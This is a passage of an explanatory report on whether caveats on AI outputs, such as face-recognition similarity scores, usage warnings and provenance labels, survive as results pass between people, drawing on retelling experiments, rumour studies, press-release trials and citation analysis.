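# Do caveats on AI outputs survive as results pass from person to person?

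## What is a caveat on an AI output, and what would it mean for it to survive?

AI systems often give caveats with their results. A caveat is anything attached to a result that limits how far people should trust it or what they may use it for, such as the score a face search program prints beside each name or a chatbot's warning that it may have a date wrong. The person who acts on a result is often not the person who first saw it. A handoff happens when one person or organisation passes the result to another who will use it or pass it on. Evidence on whether caveats survive handoffs comes from retelling experiments, wrongful arrests, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Most of the experiments did not use AI outputs.

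In an invented case, a shop camera films a theft, and the police run a still from the film through a face search of one million driving-licence photographs.

| Stage | What is on the page |
|---|---|
| Software | A ranked list of 20 faces under the heading "computer search"; a score of 0.93 beside the top face; a note that the still is dark and blurred; a warning that the result is an investigative lead only |
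| Operator | The same page, complete |
| Investigator | One photograph with a name, the words "93% match", and the warning |
| Supervisor | A draft warrant application: "Facial recognition identified the suspect", and the name |
| Judge | A sworn statement: "Police identified the suspect", and the name |

An investigative lead is information that may direct a police inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. The judge sees only the last line and must use it to decide whether there is probable cause, the standard of evidence that US law requires for an arrest warrant. The name came through all four handoffs unchanged. No one in the chain needed to intend harm. The operator sent one face because twenty seemed too many, the investigator summarised, and the supervisor tidied the wording.

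### Four kinds of caveat

The note about the dark, blurred still is a statement of uncertainty that explains why this particular result may be wrong. Such a note can matter a great deal in facial recognition. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. But those photographs were taken under mostly ideal conditions, and accuracy "falls off sharply" without them. The committee wanted any measurement of accuracy to come with an account of how the pictures were obtained.

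A confidence score expresses, or seems to express, doubt as a number, but police do not always get one. In an affidavit from NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a technical expert explained that each agency's settings determine whether the software shows scores and how many candidates it lists, sometimes a few hundred. Scores may be percentages or whole numbers out of an unknown total. If an operator sees a score of "535" without knowing the maximum, the caveat is already hard to use before the result is first passed on.

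A usage warning limits what people may do with a result. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires staff to attach one to any identification they send to another agency, saying that the result serves "only as an investigative lead" and is not a positive identification. SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison*, a 2022 document from a US working group on digital evidence, has the same rule and adds that police must complete other inquiries before an arrest. Because such a warning is identical on every result, it cannot help the reader tell a strong match from a weak one.

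A provenance label is a mark saying that AI made a text, image or finding, wholly or in part. In the invented case, the heading "computer search" is such a label. It gives the reader a reason to ask about the photograph, the score and the rules for using them. The judge, who reads only that police identified the man, has no reason to ask. The label is not a measure of quality, since a finding made by software may be better than one made by a person.

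One result can carry all four, and some can be lost while others remain. The investigator in the example still had the usage warning after the note about the blurred image was lost.

### A claim and its reliability

Without its caveats, the printout contains only the claim that this man is the thief. A claim is what a message presents as true. Reliability information is anything that helps the receiver judge how much weight the claim deserves, such as its source, the confidence behind it or the evidence for it. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) take this distinction from economic models of how people learn, where a message is a signal, the claim is the signal's value, and its reliability is the signal's precision, meaning how tightly such signals cluster around the truth.

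A rational receiver needs both, which a small calculation makes plain. Suppose a reader expects inflation of 2% and then hears a forecast of 6%. If the errors in both figures are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the best new estimate is an average weighted by precision:

new estimate = (a × 2% + b × 6%) / (a + b)

Here a is the precision of the reader's own estimate and b is the precision of the forecast. If the two are equal, the reader should move to 4%, but if the reader's own estimate is nine times as precise, the reader should move only to 2.4%. Someone who hears the 6% but learns nothing about b cannot do this calculation. The natural fallback is to assume that the forecast is about as reliable as the average forecast, which leads the reader to trust poor forecasts too much and good ones too little.

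Graeber and colleagues give the example of the "4% rule", a standard piece of advice on retirement savings. It began as a descriptive finding in a 1994 paper whose author warned that the data were unrepresentative and that it was dangerous to extrapolate from them. He later expressed surprise at how quickly people dropped those caveats when they repeated the finding. The claim was short and easy to repeat without them. In their experiments, Graeber and colleagues found that retelling lost about three times as much of the information about a claim's reliability as of the claim itself.

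### Why a similarity score is not a probability

Readers can easily mistake a face search score for the probability that two photographs show the same person. The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers computed from the pixels, then compares two templates and produces a single number for how alike they are. The National Academies note that developers often scale this similarity score to run from 0 to 1. The procedure does not count how often two photographs with that score show the same person.

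The scales also differ from product to product. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide presentation from the US standards institute NIST, lists the scores different algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm gave 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, higher than the 2025 algorithm's score, but failed to match the photographs.

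Within a single product, a higher score is better evidence than a lower one, but the gap between them may be hard to interpret. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) describes this problem for a broader class of forensic scores, in which only the rank order has meaning. A small gap between two such scores can correspond to a large difference in the strength of the evidence, or the reverse.

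People in the trade have blurred the distinction. The Security Industry Association (2019) described the score as "based on the probability that the photos are of the same person". Lawyers for a Florida man who is suing over a wrongful arrest say in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a 93% confidence score does not mean a 93% probability that the candidate is the suspect. The suit is pending and its account of the arrest is an allegation, but the lawyers are right on this technical point. The US Department of Justice recommends that police agencies train their staff to interpret similarity scores, which suggests that the meaning of the scores is not obvious.

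A real probability would have to account for how many people the software searched and how likely the offender was to be among them. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes verification, which compares a face with one known person's, as when a phone unlocks, from identification, which searches a whole database for anyone who fits. Investigators often need identification, where the size of the database matters.

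This example uses assumed figures. The police search a database of one million faces. The software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, so the search returns about ten lookalikes. The chance that the offender is in the database is one half, and if he is, the software always finds him.

- If the offender is in the database, the list has eleven names and one is right. A candidate picked at random is right 1 time in 11.
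- If the offender is not in the database, the list has ten names and all are wrong.
- Overall, a candidate picked at random is right ½ × 1/11 of the time, or 1 time in 22, which is about 4.5%.

Each of those lookalikes could have a high score, since the software listed them for their resemblance. A larger database would tend to add more of them, although Grother notes that some algorithms hold the rate of false matches roughly constant as the database grows. Many police searches have no cut-off score. In what Grother calls investigation mode, the software returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, so it produces a full list even when the offender's photograph is not in the database.

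The figure of 1 in 22 applies to a random candidate, but an operator would normally start at the top of the list. When the photographs are good, the top candidate is much more likely to be correct than a random one. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of the face search software in Britain's Police National Database, reports tests in which the top candidate was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, all for people who were in the reference database. In the example above, the offender is in the database only half the time, so with the same performance the top candidate would be correct about half the time, before anyone looks at the score.

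When the National Physical Laboratory searched a face database for people who were not in it, no candidate passed a score threshold of 0.9. At 0.8, false candidates passed in 0.04% of searches for White subjects and 5.5% of searches for Black subjects. A score just above 0.8 was therefore much weaker evidence for some faces than for others, and nobody could have learned that from the score alone.

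Developers can use test data of this kind to convert scores into probabilities, which is called calibration. *FairCal* (2021) defines a system as calibrated if, among all pairs of photographs to which it assigns confidence c, the true share of matches is c. For example, 93 in 100 of the pairs marked 0.93 show the same person. To calibrate the software, developers run it on pairs with known answers and learn a map from scores to probabilities. The map is calibrated for the mix of pairs they used, so if half of those pairs were true matches, its probabilities will be far too high in a search of a million faces where at most one person is the right one.

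Forensic laboratories avoid part of this problem by reporting a likelihood ratio. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, explains the ratio as the chance of getting this score from two photographs of one person, divided by the chance of getting it from photographs of two different people. At a ratio of 1,000, the first chance should be 1,000 times as large as the second. To judge how likely it is that both photographs show the same person, the reader multiplies the ratio by the odds that held before the comparison. If the offender is certainly one of a million people and nothing else singles anyone out, the odds against any one of them start at about a million to one. A ratio of 1,000 reduces those odds to about a thousand to one.

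Even a properly calibrated ratio needs a caveat. Geradts generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups and tested eight face recognition systems on them. Results hardly differed between groups on passport photographs. On simulated CCTV and video, using a single calibration for everyone overstated the evidence against South and Southeast Asian faces and understated the evidence against European ones. The most extreme groups differed by a factor of about five. Tests on real faces showed errors in the same direction, though the effect was smaller on one set of cleaner images.

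### Three ways to fail

A caveat can fail to survive because someone leaves it out. The operator received the note about the blurred still but didn't pass it on. Omission is the easiest failure to detect, because anyone with both documents can compare them. It is also not always a mistake. If the man's fingerprints later turn up on the till, the quality of the still matters much less.

A caveat can also arrive altered. The score of 0.93 reached the investigator as "93% match", which a reader will probably take as near certainty. A check that only looked for a confidence figure in the file would have missed the change. A specific doubt about one photograph can likewise turn into a general remark that no technology is perfect.

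A caveat can also arrive intact and have no effect. The investigator received the full warning that the result was only a lead, and wrote the warrant application anyway. Detecting this requires comparing the decisions of people who saw the caveat with those of people who did not, because comparing documents cannot reveal it. A caveat survives in the full sense when the last person in the chain gives the claim as much weight as a proper reading of the original page would justify.

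Most attempts to measure survival start with omission. The retention rate is the share of caveats present before a handoff that are still present after it. In the simplest model, every handoff has the same retention rate, p, and the share left after n handoffs is pⁿ. If p is 0.9, the four handoffs in the invented case would leave 66% of the caveats, and a fifth handoff, say to a prosecutor, would leave 59%. If p is 0.5, five handoffs would leave 3%. Losses that seem tolerable to each person who causes them can therefore remove a large share of the caveats by the end.

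The model assumes that losses are equal and independent, but real chains may have neither property. One bad handoff can remove most of the caveats. For example, four handoffs with a survival probability of 0.98 and one with 0.1 leave only 9%. Caveats also differ in how well they last. Suppose half are printed on a compulsory form and never drop out, while the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.8. The average survival rate at the first handoff is still 0.9, but 66% remain after five handoffs instead of 59%, because the fragile caveats are lost early. The formula also leaves out recovery, though a supervisor can get every caveat back by asking the operator for the original printout.

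## How much is lost when one person tells another?

The creator of the 4% rule saw people drop his caveats, but one anecdote cannot show how common or how large such losses are. To measure these losses, Graeber and colleagues ran a series of online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants listened to economic forecasts and passed them on by voice message. Others then heard either the original recording or a retelling. Comparing the two groups of listeners shows how much the retelling lost.

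### The forecasts and the messages

The main experiment took place in November 2023, with 540 speakers and 1,510 listeners in the United States. Each speaker heard two roughly one-minute forecasts, one about house prices in New York and one about Walmart's revenue. The researchers withheld the names of the city and the retailer so that nobody could look up the answer. They wrote the scripts from arguments in real news coverage, and two actors read them.

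The claim was the forecaster's prediction of either a strong rise or a strong fall. The forecaster also sounded either reliable or unreliable. For some participants, the reliable and unreliable scripts differed only in marker words, such as "definitely" or "possibly", and in a closing statement of high or low confidence. Others heard either a forecaster with 20 years in the business and a stack of analysts' reports, or one who got the idea from a friend whose cousin or uncle was an economist. Both methods gave similar results, and the figures below combine them.

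Each speaker then recorded a version of both forecasts from memory. One in ten speakers had a chance to win $20, and that chance was higher the closer their message came to shifting listeners' beliefs as much as the original did. The instructions simply advised speakers to pass on anything that would affect how people change their beliefs. A speaker who turned a shaky guess into a firm prediction was therefore less likely to win the money.

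Listeners first guessed how the growth rate would change. They then heard one recording, knowing whether it was an original or a retelling, and guessed again. They also estimated what the original forecaster had predicted, and how likely that prediction was to fall within one percentage point of the truth. This last answer measures how reliable the listener thought the forecast was.

### How to calculate the loss

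A good summary can keep information while using fewer words, so counting words would not measure the loss. Graeber and colleagues instead measured how well listeners could still tell different originals apart:

loss = 1 − (gap among listeners to retellings / gap among listeners to originals)

Among people who heard an original, those given the "rise" script put the forecaster's prediction 1.37 standard deviations higher than those given the "fall" script. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread.) Among people who heard a retelling, the gap was 0.88. For reliability, the gap between the two kinds of script shrank from 1.18 to 0.12.

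Graeber and colleagues put the losses at 34% for the claim and 91% for its reliability. Their regressions give nearly the same figures, 35.5% and 90.1%. The loss for reliability is a little over two and a half times the loss for the claim, which they round up to three. In *Lost in Transmission*, an earlier version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2024) wrote "more than twice as much", which is the safer summary.

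The transcripts show the same pattern. Two people and the language model GPT-4 each coded the messages. Depending on the coder, 87% to 95% of messages stated the claim and 30% to 45% gave some sign of its reliability, with even a single "might" counting as a sign. The reliability figures are rough because the coders often disagreed about them. Longer messages were no more likely to include reliability information. Among those of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, all three coders found it in only 20%. Speakers who talked for longer mostly gave more of the arguments behind the forecast. Tone of voice did not supply the missing information either, since speakers hesitated about as often when retelling a confident forecast as when retelling an uncertain one.

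Messages that leave out reliability altogether explain only part of the loss. Even in messages that all three coders agreed conveyed something about reliability, about 70% of the distinction disappeared. Graeber and colleagues estimate that complete omission accounts for 30% to 50% of the difference between the two losses. The rest comes from messages that kept one sign of doubt or confidence and dropped several others. A retention rate that only counts caveats as present or absent would not measure this partial loss.

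### Weak claims gain and strong claims lose

Retelling removed most of the difference in ratings between reliable and unreliable forecasts, but it did not make forecasts sound more certain overall. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who heard the originals rated the reliable forecasts about 30 points above the unreliable ones. After one retelling the gap was about 3 points, because ratings of the unreliable forecasts had risen and ratings of the reliable ones had fallen by similar amounts. The average rating stayed the same, although listeners knew they were hearing the forecast second-hand.

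The next table shows how far listeners moved their forecasts in the direction of the claim, in standard deviations, averaged over rises and falls.

| | Heard the original | Heard a retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable forecast | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Unreliable forecast | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Retelling cut the effect of a reliable forecast by about half but left the effect of an unreliable one about the same. It blurred the claim, so listeners changed their views less in both cases. It also hid how reliable the forecast was, which further reduced the effect of reliable forecasts but increased the effect of unreliable ones, roughly offsetting the blurring. As a result, reliable forecasts lost their advantage over unreliable ones.

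If the same happens to AI outputs, a strong face match and a weak one will look much alike to the last reader. Telling that reader to be more sceptical of everything would not help much, because the reader still could not tell which match was weak.

### Why speakers leave it out

Speakers seemed to think that reliability mattered almost as much as the claim itself. Graeber and colleagues asked a third of them afterwards how much each kind of information would raise their chance of the bonus, and the average answers were 71% for the claim and 68% for its reliability. Yet in another third of the sample, 64% admitted that they had not passed on the claim's reliability.

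A separate experiment, with 501 speakers and 1,509 listeners, tested this by offering speakers money for accuracy. Other participants would mark each transcript out of ten, and a speaker needed an average of eight to qualify for the $20. Half the speakers would get a single mark for overall accuracy. The other half knew that the markers would score the claim and its reliability separately and weight them equally. Across both groups, the losses were 33.5% for the claim and 69.6% for its reliability. Reliability loss was about 65% with the separate mark and 73% without it, only a modest difference.

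Difficulty does not explain the result either. The researchers let 97 speakers choose which kind of information their payment would depend on, and 62% chose reliability. The speakers rated reliability as slightly easier to convey, and nearly all of them conveyed the kind they had chosen.

Speakers still knew how far to trust the forecast but did not say so. When the researchers asked them after the recording, speakers in the main experiment could tell a reliable forecast from an unreliable one about as well as people who had just heard the original. When the loss is measured from the speakers' own beliefs, instead of those of people who heard the original, it is 7% for the claim and 87% for its reliability.

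That left the possibility that reliability does not come to mind while a person is busy talking. To test it, Graeber and colleagues repeated the equal-payment experiment with 244 new speakers and 1,010 new listeners, and made three changes:

- Speakers answered extra questions to check that they knew what to convey.
- Just before each recording they had to tick both "level" (the claim) and "reliability" on a list.
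- A reminder of both stayed on the recording screen in large red type.

Nearly 80% of messages now mentioned reliability, and the difference between the two losses disappeared. The loss was in fact slightly smaller for reliability (39%) than for the claim (53%).

This is the study's best evidence for the memory explanation, but the three changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show what the red text would do alone. It also used different speakers, recruited two months after those in the equal-payment experiment, rather than randomly assigning people from one sample to the two experiments. Even with the reminder, more than a third of the reliability information disappeared, and the loss of the claim rose from under 40% to 53%, perhaps because speakers devoted more of their message to reliability.

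The remaining loss of information about reliability was uneven. Listeners to retellings now rated unreliable forecasts about as low as listeners to the originals did, but reliable forecasts still seemed less reliable than they were. This is reassuring if the main worry is that warnings get lost. Speakers may find doubts easier to pass on once they have them in mind. But the reminders could also have produced this pattern by making every retelling sound more doubtful, and Graeber and colleagues do not claim to know which happened.

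### Adding a number

AI systems often express confidence as a number, which might be easier to repeat than a tone of doubt. Graeber and colleagues tested this in June 2024 with 181 speakers and 834 listeners. This time, the forecaster ended with a predicted change, such as 8%, and a stated confidence of either "more than 90%" or "only 10%".

About half the messages now mentioned reliability, but only a quarter repeated the confidence figure, compared with 45% that repeated the predicted change. Measured through listeners' beliefs, the loss of information about reliability was 88.8%, almost the same as before. It stayed high because the figures also made the originals clearer. People who heard an original now rated the reliable forecasts 44 points above the unreliable ones, up from 30, so more information was lost when a speaker left the figure out.

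The loss of the claim fell to 12.8%, but this estimate is very imprecise because there were so few speakers (standard error 15.6 points). The two losses were closer together when measured by how far listeners moved their own forecasts, at 41% for the claim and 78% for its reliability. The experiment supports the view that a number does not keep reliability information from being left out. It is weaker evidence that numbers widen the difference between the two losses.

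### Why reliability does not come to mind

Graeber and colleagues suggest that people are out of practice at saying how reliable their information is, because others rarely ask. They used a language model to search 1,251 recordings of everyday British conversations and found 70,974 questions. Only 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Two of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could only have known second-hand, such as a weather forecast or a news story, asked this.

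People are more likely to express certainty or doubt when someone else has just done so. About a quarter of the questions contained some expression of certainty or doubt, and the answers to these were about 10 percentage points more likely to contain one too. That could be because people hedge both questions and answers when the subject is uncertain. The main experiment is a better test because it randomly chose which forecasts a speaker heard together. When the other forecast contained no words expressing certainty or doubt, all the coders agreed that the speaker had passed on reliability in 13% of messages. When it did contain such words, they agreed in about 24%. Hearing somebody express doubt or confidence about house prices made speakers more likely to mention the reliability of a forecast about a shop.

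Television news shows a similar pattern. The researchers compared CNN, Fox News and MSNBC from 2010 to 2024 with an index of economic uncertainty drawn from newspapers. When a channel had used many words such as "perhaps" and "unclear" the day before, its economic coverage followed the index more closely. Such words on rival channels had no clear effect. This evidence is more indirect than the experiments because it relies on word counts and uses newspapers as a stand-in for how uncertain the economy really was.

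Statements of reliability may also be lost because they are hard to tell apart in memory. "Maybe" and "I'm quite sure" could come from any conversation, unlike an argument about building permits in one city. In the British recordings, expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar in meaning to each other than claims were. If this is part of the cause, people should easily forget a standard warning printed on every result, and remember a note about one dark, blurred still for longer. Graeber and colleagues did not test that prediction.

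### What happens over several handoffs

In all of these experiments, information was passed on only once. The participants were strangers recruited online, who spoke from memory and could not ask each other questions. A police officer or a doctor knows more about the subject and has more at stake than these participants did, and can often attach the original document. The forecasts came from people, and the experiments described below did not use AI outputs either, so applying any of this to AI means inferring from how people retell human information.

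A 91% loss at one handoff also does not justify using the formula pⁿ to conclude that nothing remains after two. Researchers study later handoffs with a transmission chain, in which each participant receives only the previous participant's version.

Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler used chains of four people to compare probabilities expressed in words with those expressed in numbers. Their 204 participants retold statements from official documents on politics, the environment, public health and the economy. In one statement, a Russian anti-satellite missile was "likely" to be operational within three years. Other versions gave a 75% chance, a range of 70–80%, or some combination of these. Half the messages started from a low probability of 25%.

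Messages that used words were the most likely to change, and purely numerical ones were the least likely. The distortion grew from one person to the next only when the probability was given in words alone. In the other five formats, it stayed about constant along the chain. Low probabilities drifted towards the middle, so unlikely events tended to sound more likely by the end, while high probabilities showed no clear drift. These results come from a conference poster, which gives much less detail than a full paper.

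Differences between the tasks may explain why numbers held up in the chains but not in the voice messages. In the chains, the probability was part of a single sentence, and the purpose of the task was to pass it on. In the voice messages, the confidence figure came at the end of a minute of argument, so it was one of many things to pass on. Together, the results suggest that a number is less likely than a word to change when people pass it on, but that they may still leave it out. The numbers also meant different things. A 75% chance that a missile will be ready is a claim about the world, and it does not indicate how good the evidence for that claim is.

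Longer stories put more pressure on retellers to choose what to keep. In *Uncertain evidence statements and guilt perception in iterative reproductions of crime stories*, Kreiss, Franke and Degen (2019) had 74 students read short news reports of crimes and rewrite them from memory. Each report ended with a sentence that described the evidence against the suspects as either overwhelming or too thin for rushed conclusions. The researchers built 50 chains of five retellings from what the students wrote.

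The reports shrank from an average of 159 words to 25, and hedges such as "allegedly" and "about" made up a smaller share of the words at each step. One original report was about two boys, aged 12 and 13, who had allegedly destroyed 50 beehives in Iowa, and it ended by calling the evidence overwhelming. The fifth version was a single sentence about their arrest and the ten years they faced in jail, and it didn't mention the evidence.

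By that measure the caveats survived poorly, but readers' judgements of the evidence deteriorated less than the word counts would suggest. Kreiss and colleagues collected ratings of the stories from 4,573 other people. Ratings of the evidence's strength fell with each retelling when the original evidence was strong, and stayed about level when it was weak. After five handoffs readers still saw a difference between strong and weak evidence, but the fitted trends suggest that it had roughly halved.

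This loss is much slower than the 90% loss that Graeber and colleagues found after one handoff. One plausible reason is that the strength of the evidence in a crime story bears directly on whether the suspects did it. The students also wrote their versions, which gave them more time to choose their words than a speaker has. In both studies, strong evidence lost some of its force, but weak evidence did not come to look strong.

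Even hedges that survive may not change what readers believe. When the evidence was weak, readers rated the suspects as more likely to be guilty than they thought the author believed, and the difference was largest in stories with many hedges. Hedging lowered readers' estimates of what the author believed, but had no clear effect on their own beliefs.

### How sources get shorter

A claim's source also helps people judge how reliable the claim is, but people change the source when they pass the claim on. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, gave participants an alarming rumour, for example that a bear had escaped from the zoo, and asked them to warn their best friend. The friend then asked how they knew. Some participants had been given a credible source for the rumour, such as a friend's father who worked at the zoo.

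In the larger of two such experiments, with 694 people, 36.5% of the retellings that should have included the credible source omitted it, even after someone had asked directly where the story came from. Participants invented a credible source in only 3.1% of the cases where there had been none. The true loss rate was probably higher, because the researchers excluded people who gave no identifiable source.

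Many of those who kept the credible source removed a person from the chain, which Altay and colleagues call source shortening. If a friend says that the rumour came from another friend, whose father works at the zoo, the father is three steps away from the listener, after the friend and the friend's friend. But most people who mentioned a credible source placed it two steps away. Something similar happened in the invented police case, where the judge was told "Police identified the suspect." That wording leaves out the software and makes the identification sound closer to first-hand.

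A rumour is easier to believe when it seems to have passed through fewer people. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the plausibility of a rumour from a credible friend of a friend at 4.11 on average, and at 3.33 when there was an extra friend in between. The difference was smaller in a repeat of the experiment (3.68 against 3.19). Retelling made both weak and strong forecasts in the voice messages more moderate, but leaving a person out of the chain makes a claim seem better founded than it is.

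Altay and colleagues observed one handoff and used a model to estimate what would happen over many. If each person hears the rumour from only one other, people drop credible sources more often than they invent them, and such sources become rare. In the long run, about 80% of rumours are attributed simply to "a friend". The result depends on how many people each person hears from. In the experiments, 45% of people who received a rumour from a credible friend of a friend passed it on with that attribution. If everyone hears the rumour from two people, each person who uses the attribution leads 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 others on average to repeat it, and it slowly dies out. With three people the figure is 1.35, and it spreads.

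The model concerns an attribution that is often wrong by the time people repeat it, but the same arithmetic would apply to an accurate caveat. A person who receives a result by three separate routes is more likely to hear the caveat at least once than someone who receives it by only one, as the judge in the police case did.

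## Why do organisations drop caveats that nobody has forgotten?

The speakers in the voice-message experiments worked from memory, and on-screen reminders recovered much of what they would otherwise have left out. Office staff usually have the original document open when they write the next one, yet caveats disappear there too. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) describes a cause that does not depend on memory. It uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for when someone draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence.

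Suppose a sales analyst studies a few years of patchy orders and thinks a company will sell about 10,000 units next year, though anything from 7,000 to 14,000 is plausible. The analyst reports only the 10,000, and the factory, the warehouse and the finance department all plan for that number. They don't have the order data, so they can't check the forecast themselves and can only ask whether the analyst is usually right.

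Sharing a single figure helps the company keep its departments' plans consistent. If each department picked its own figure from the range, the factory might make 13,000 units for a warehouse with room for 8,000. But without the range, nobody outside the sales office knows it would be wise to keep some capacity spare.

Dropping caveats is more dangerous when people combine several conclusions into a new one. Suppose a plan works only if three reports are all correct, and each writer was 80% sure of their own. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A manager who received the reports without those doubts cannot know that. A US Senate inquiry criticised intelligence analysts for layering judgements like this in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

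### No room for doubt

Sometimes the writer has nowhere to put a doubt. In remarks reported by the National Academies, the economist Charles Manski gave the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how a bill before the US Congress would affect the budget over ten years. The effects of new laws are hard to foresee, but the office gives a single prediction with no numerical measure of uncertainty. Federal agencies usually publish growth and poverty rates in the same way. Manski criticised the forecasters for assuming more than their data support, though he did not call this fraud. Government work doesn't require single figures, since the National Weather Service does try to communicate its uncertainty openly.

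A caveat also takes up space. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, a 2020 follow-up to earlier research on exaggeration, attributes most overstatement to a wish to be striking, clear and accessible, not to an intent to mislead. Lack of space cannot fully explain why caveats are dropped, though, because the longer voice messages mentioned reliability no more often than the shorter ones.

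Some experts leave out their uncertainty because they think that is more honest. Baruch Fischhoff reports in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology) that they think stating it explicitly would imply more precision than they have. An engineer who cannot say whether the chance of a failure is 5% or 15% may feel that any number would mislead. But readers then have to guess how solid the evidence is, and Fischhoff blames the expert if they guess wrong.

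### From press release to news story

Press releases offer a good test of these explanations, because journalists write with the release in front of them. For *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) worked with nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders, which sent them 312 health releases shortly before publication. For each release, the researchers randomly suggested a caveat, more careful wording of the main claims, both, or only a trivial change such as "drink" for "beverage". A typical caveat was that a study was observational and so could not show that drinking wine caused cancer. The press officers could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. The researchers then found and coded 2,257 news stories.

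The researchers proposed 111 statements about whether a study could show cause and effect. The press offices rejected 45 of them, so those statements never reached journalists. For experiments, the statement was an assurance rather than a caveat, but nearly three-quarters of the releases were about observational studies.

When a release contained such a statement, 20% of the resulting stories had one too, which is the retention rate for this handoff. Journalists added one themselves in under 1% of stories based on releases without it, although the scientific paper would normally have described the study's design.

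Cautious wording in the claim itself did better. These are the figures for observational studies alone:

| Share of news stories with | Release had it | Release did not |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious headline | 56% | 23% |
| A cautious main claim | 64% | 34% |
| An explicit caveat | 20% | 1% |

Some of the gap between the rows arises because a third of the stories used cautious wording for the main claim even when the release did not. But cautious wording might also last longer than a separate caveat because a journalist who copies "may increase cancer risk" copies the "may" too, while keeping a sentence from further down the page takes a separate decision.

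All of these percentages compare releases by their final wording, which the researchers did not control. Press offices that accept caveats might also deal with more careful reporters. The randomised comparison is fairer but much weaker. When the researchers had tried to add a statement about causality to the release, 15% of stories included one, compared with 10% when they had not, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups of releases had ended up too similar, because some press offices ignored the advice and others had begun to write caveats unprompted.

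The trial also gives press officers little reason to worry that caveats will reduce coverage. Releases with a causality statement got coverage 66% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. In the randomised comparison, the corresponding figures were 53% and 56%, which did not differ significantly.

### Do hedged findings spread less?

On social media, scientific findings do seem to spread slightly less when they are expressed with uncertainty. For *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (2024), Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues collected tweets from November 2017 to January 2023 that contained phrases such as "new paper" or "study shows". They used a language model trained on scientific findings to score how uncertain each tweet sounded. Their main analysis covered 2,162,661 tweets from 888,352 users.

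Users who generally sounded less certain got about 10% fewer retweets for each standard deviation of uncertainty. Such users may differ in many other ways, so comparing tweets by the same person is more useful. In that comparison, one standard deviation of extra uncertainty went with about 4% fewer retweets after adjusting for length, emotional language and other features, or 2% fewer before adjusting. The uncertainty scores were rough, with a correlation of only 0.42 with human ratings on 100 tweets picked from the two extremes. Measurement error of this kind could make a real effect look smaller than it is.

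To test for cause and effect, Stavrova and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a confident and a doubtful version of each of ten real tweets. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic improves protein absorption or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. Each of the 292 participants read five confident tweets and five doubtful ones. They were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the doubtful tweets and trusted them 0.39 standard deviations less.

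The confident versions scored about the same as an average tweet in the main sample, while the doubtful versions scored close to the highest of any tweet there. So a single well-placed "may" would probably reduce sharing less than the doubtful versions did. The participants also reported only what they would consider sharing, which may differ from what they actually share.

These results are more compatible with the press-release trial than they seem. A journalist can report the story without the caveat, so the caveat need not put the journalist off. A retweet passes on the whole message, so a reader who doesn't want to share the doubt can't share the finding either. Over many such choices, confident messages would make up a growing share of what people see, even if nobody edited them.

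AI results inside an organisation are probably more like the news story, because an officer or a manager rewrites them and can keep only the useful part.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

Scientists cite their sources so that readers can trace claims back to the evidence. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined the citations behind a single claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the protein or related molecules in this disease, and traced 675 citations among them.

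Part of the claim was about when amyloid deposits appear. A research group had suggested, only as a hypothesis, that the deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited that work but dropped the "may", stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Across the field, 27 papers made some version of the timing claim, with 37 citations in support. Nine of those citations were to papers that did not discuss timing.

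Evidence against the broader claim, by contrast, was rarely cited. Ten papers contained original data on whether the molecules were specifically present in these patients' muscles. Four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations. One laboratory had written all four, as well as two of the six critical papers. Its members cited other original data on amyloid 104 times but never cited one of their own critical papers, and it is hard to believe that they had forgotten it.

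Most researchers outside that laboratory may never have known about the critical data. Greenberg counted the chains of citations supporting the claim and found that 95% of them ran through four review articles by one research group. Someone who trusts a review has little reason to open the studies behind it. This is another example of uncertainty absorption, although here anyone could have looked up the evidence.

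Greenberg also thinks incentives played a part. Funders want a strong hypothesis drawn from published work, and researchers whose experiment found nothing have little to write about later. The US National Institutes of Health released nine successful grant applications to him, and eight contained the same kinds of distortion. In one, the applicants justified their project by saying that amyloid builds up early. They cited two papers for this, but one called it a hypothesis and the other called it only likely.

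Greenberg studied only one belief, which he chose himself, and did not compare it with an ordinary, well-founded claim. He did not test whether the belief was true. He also had to judge what each citing sentence meant, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers. The study is good evidence that citation can remove the doubt from a claim, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Everyone thought someone else had checked

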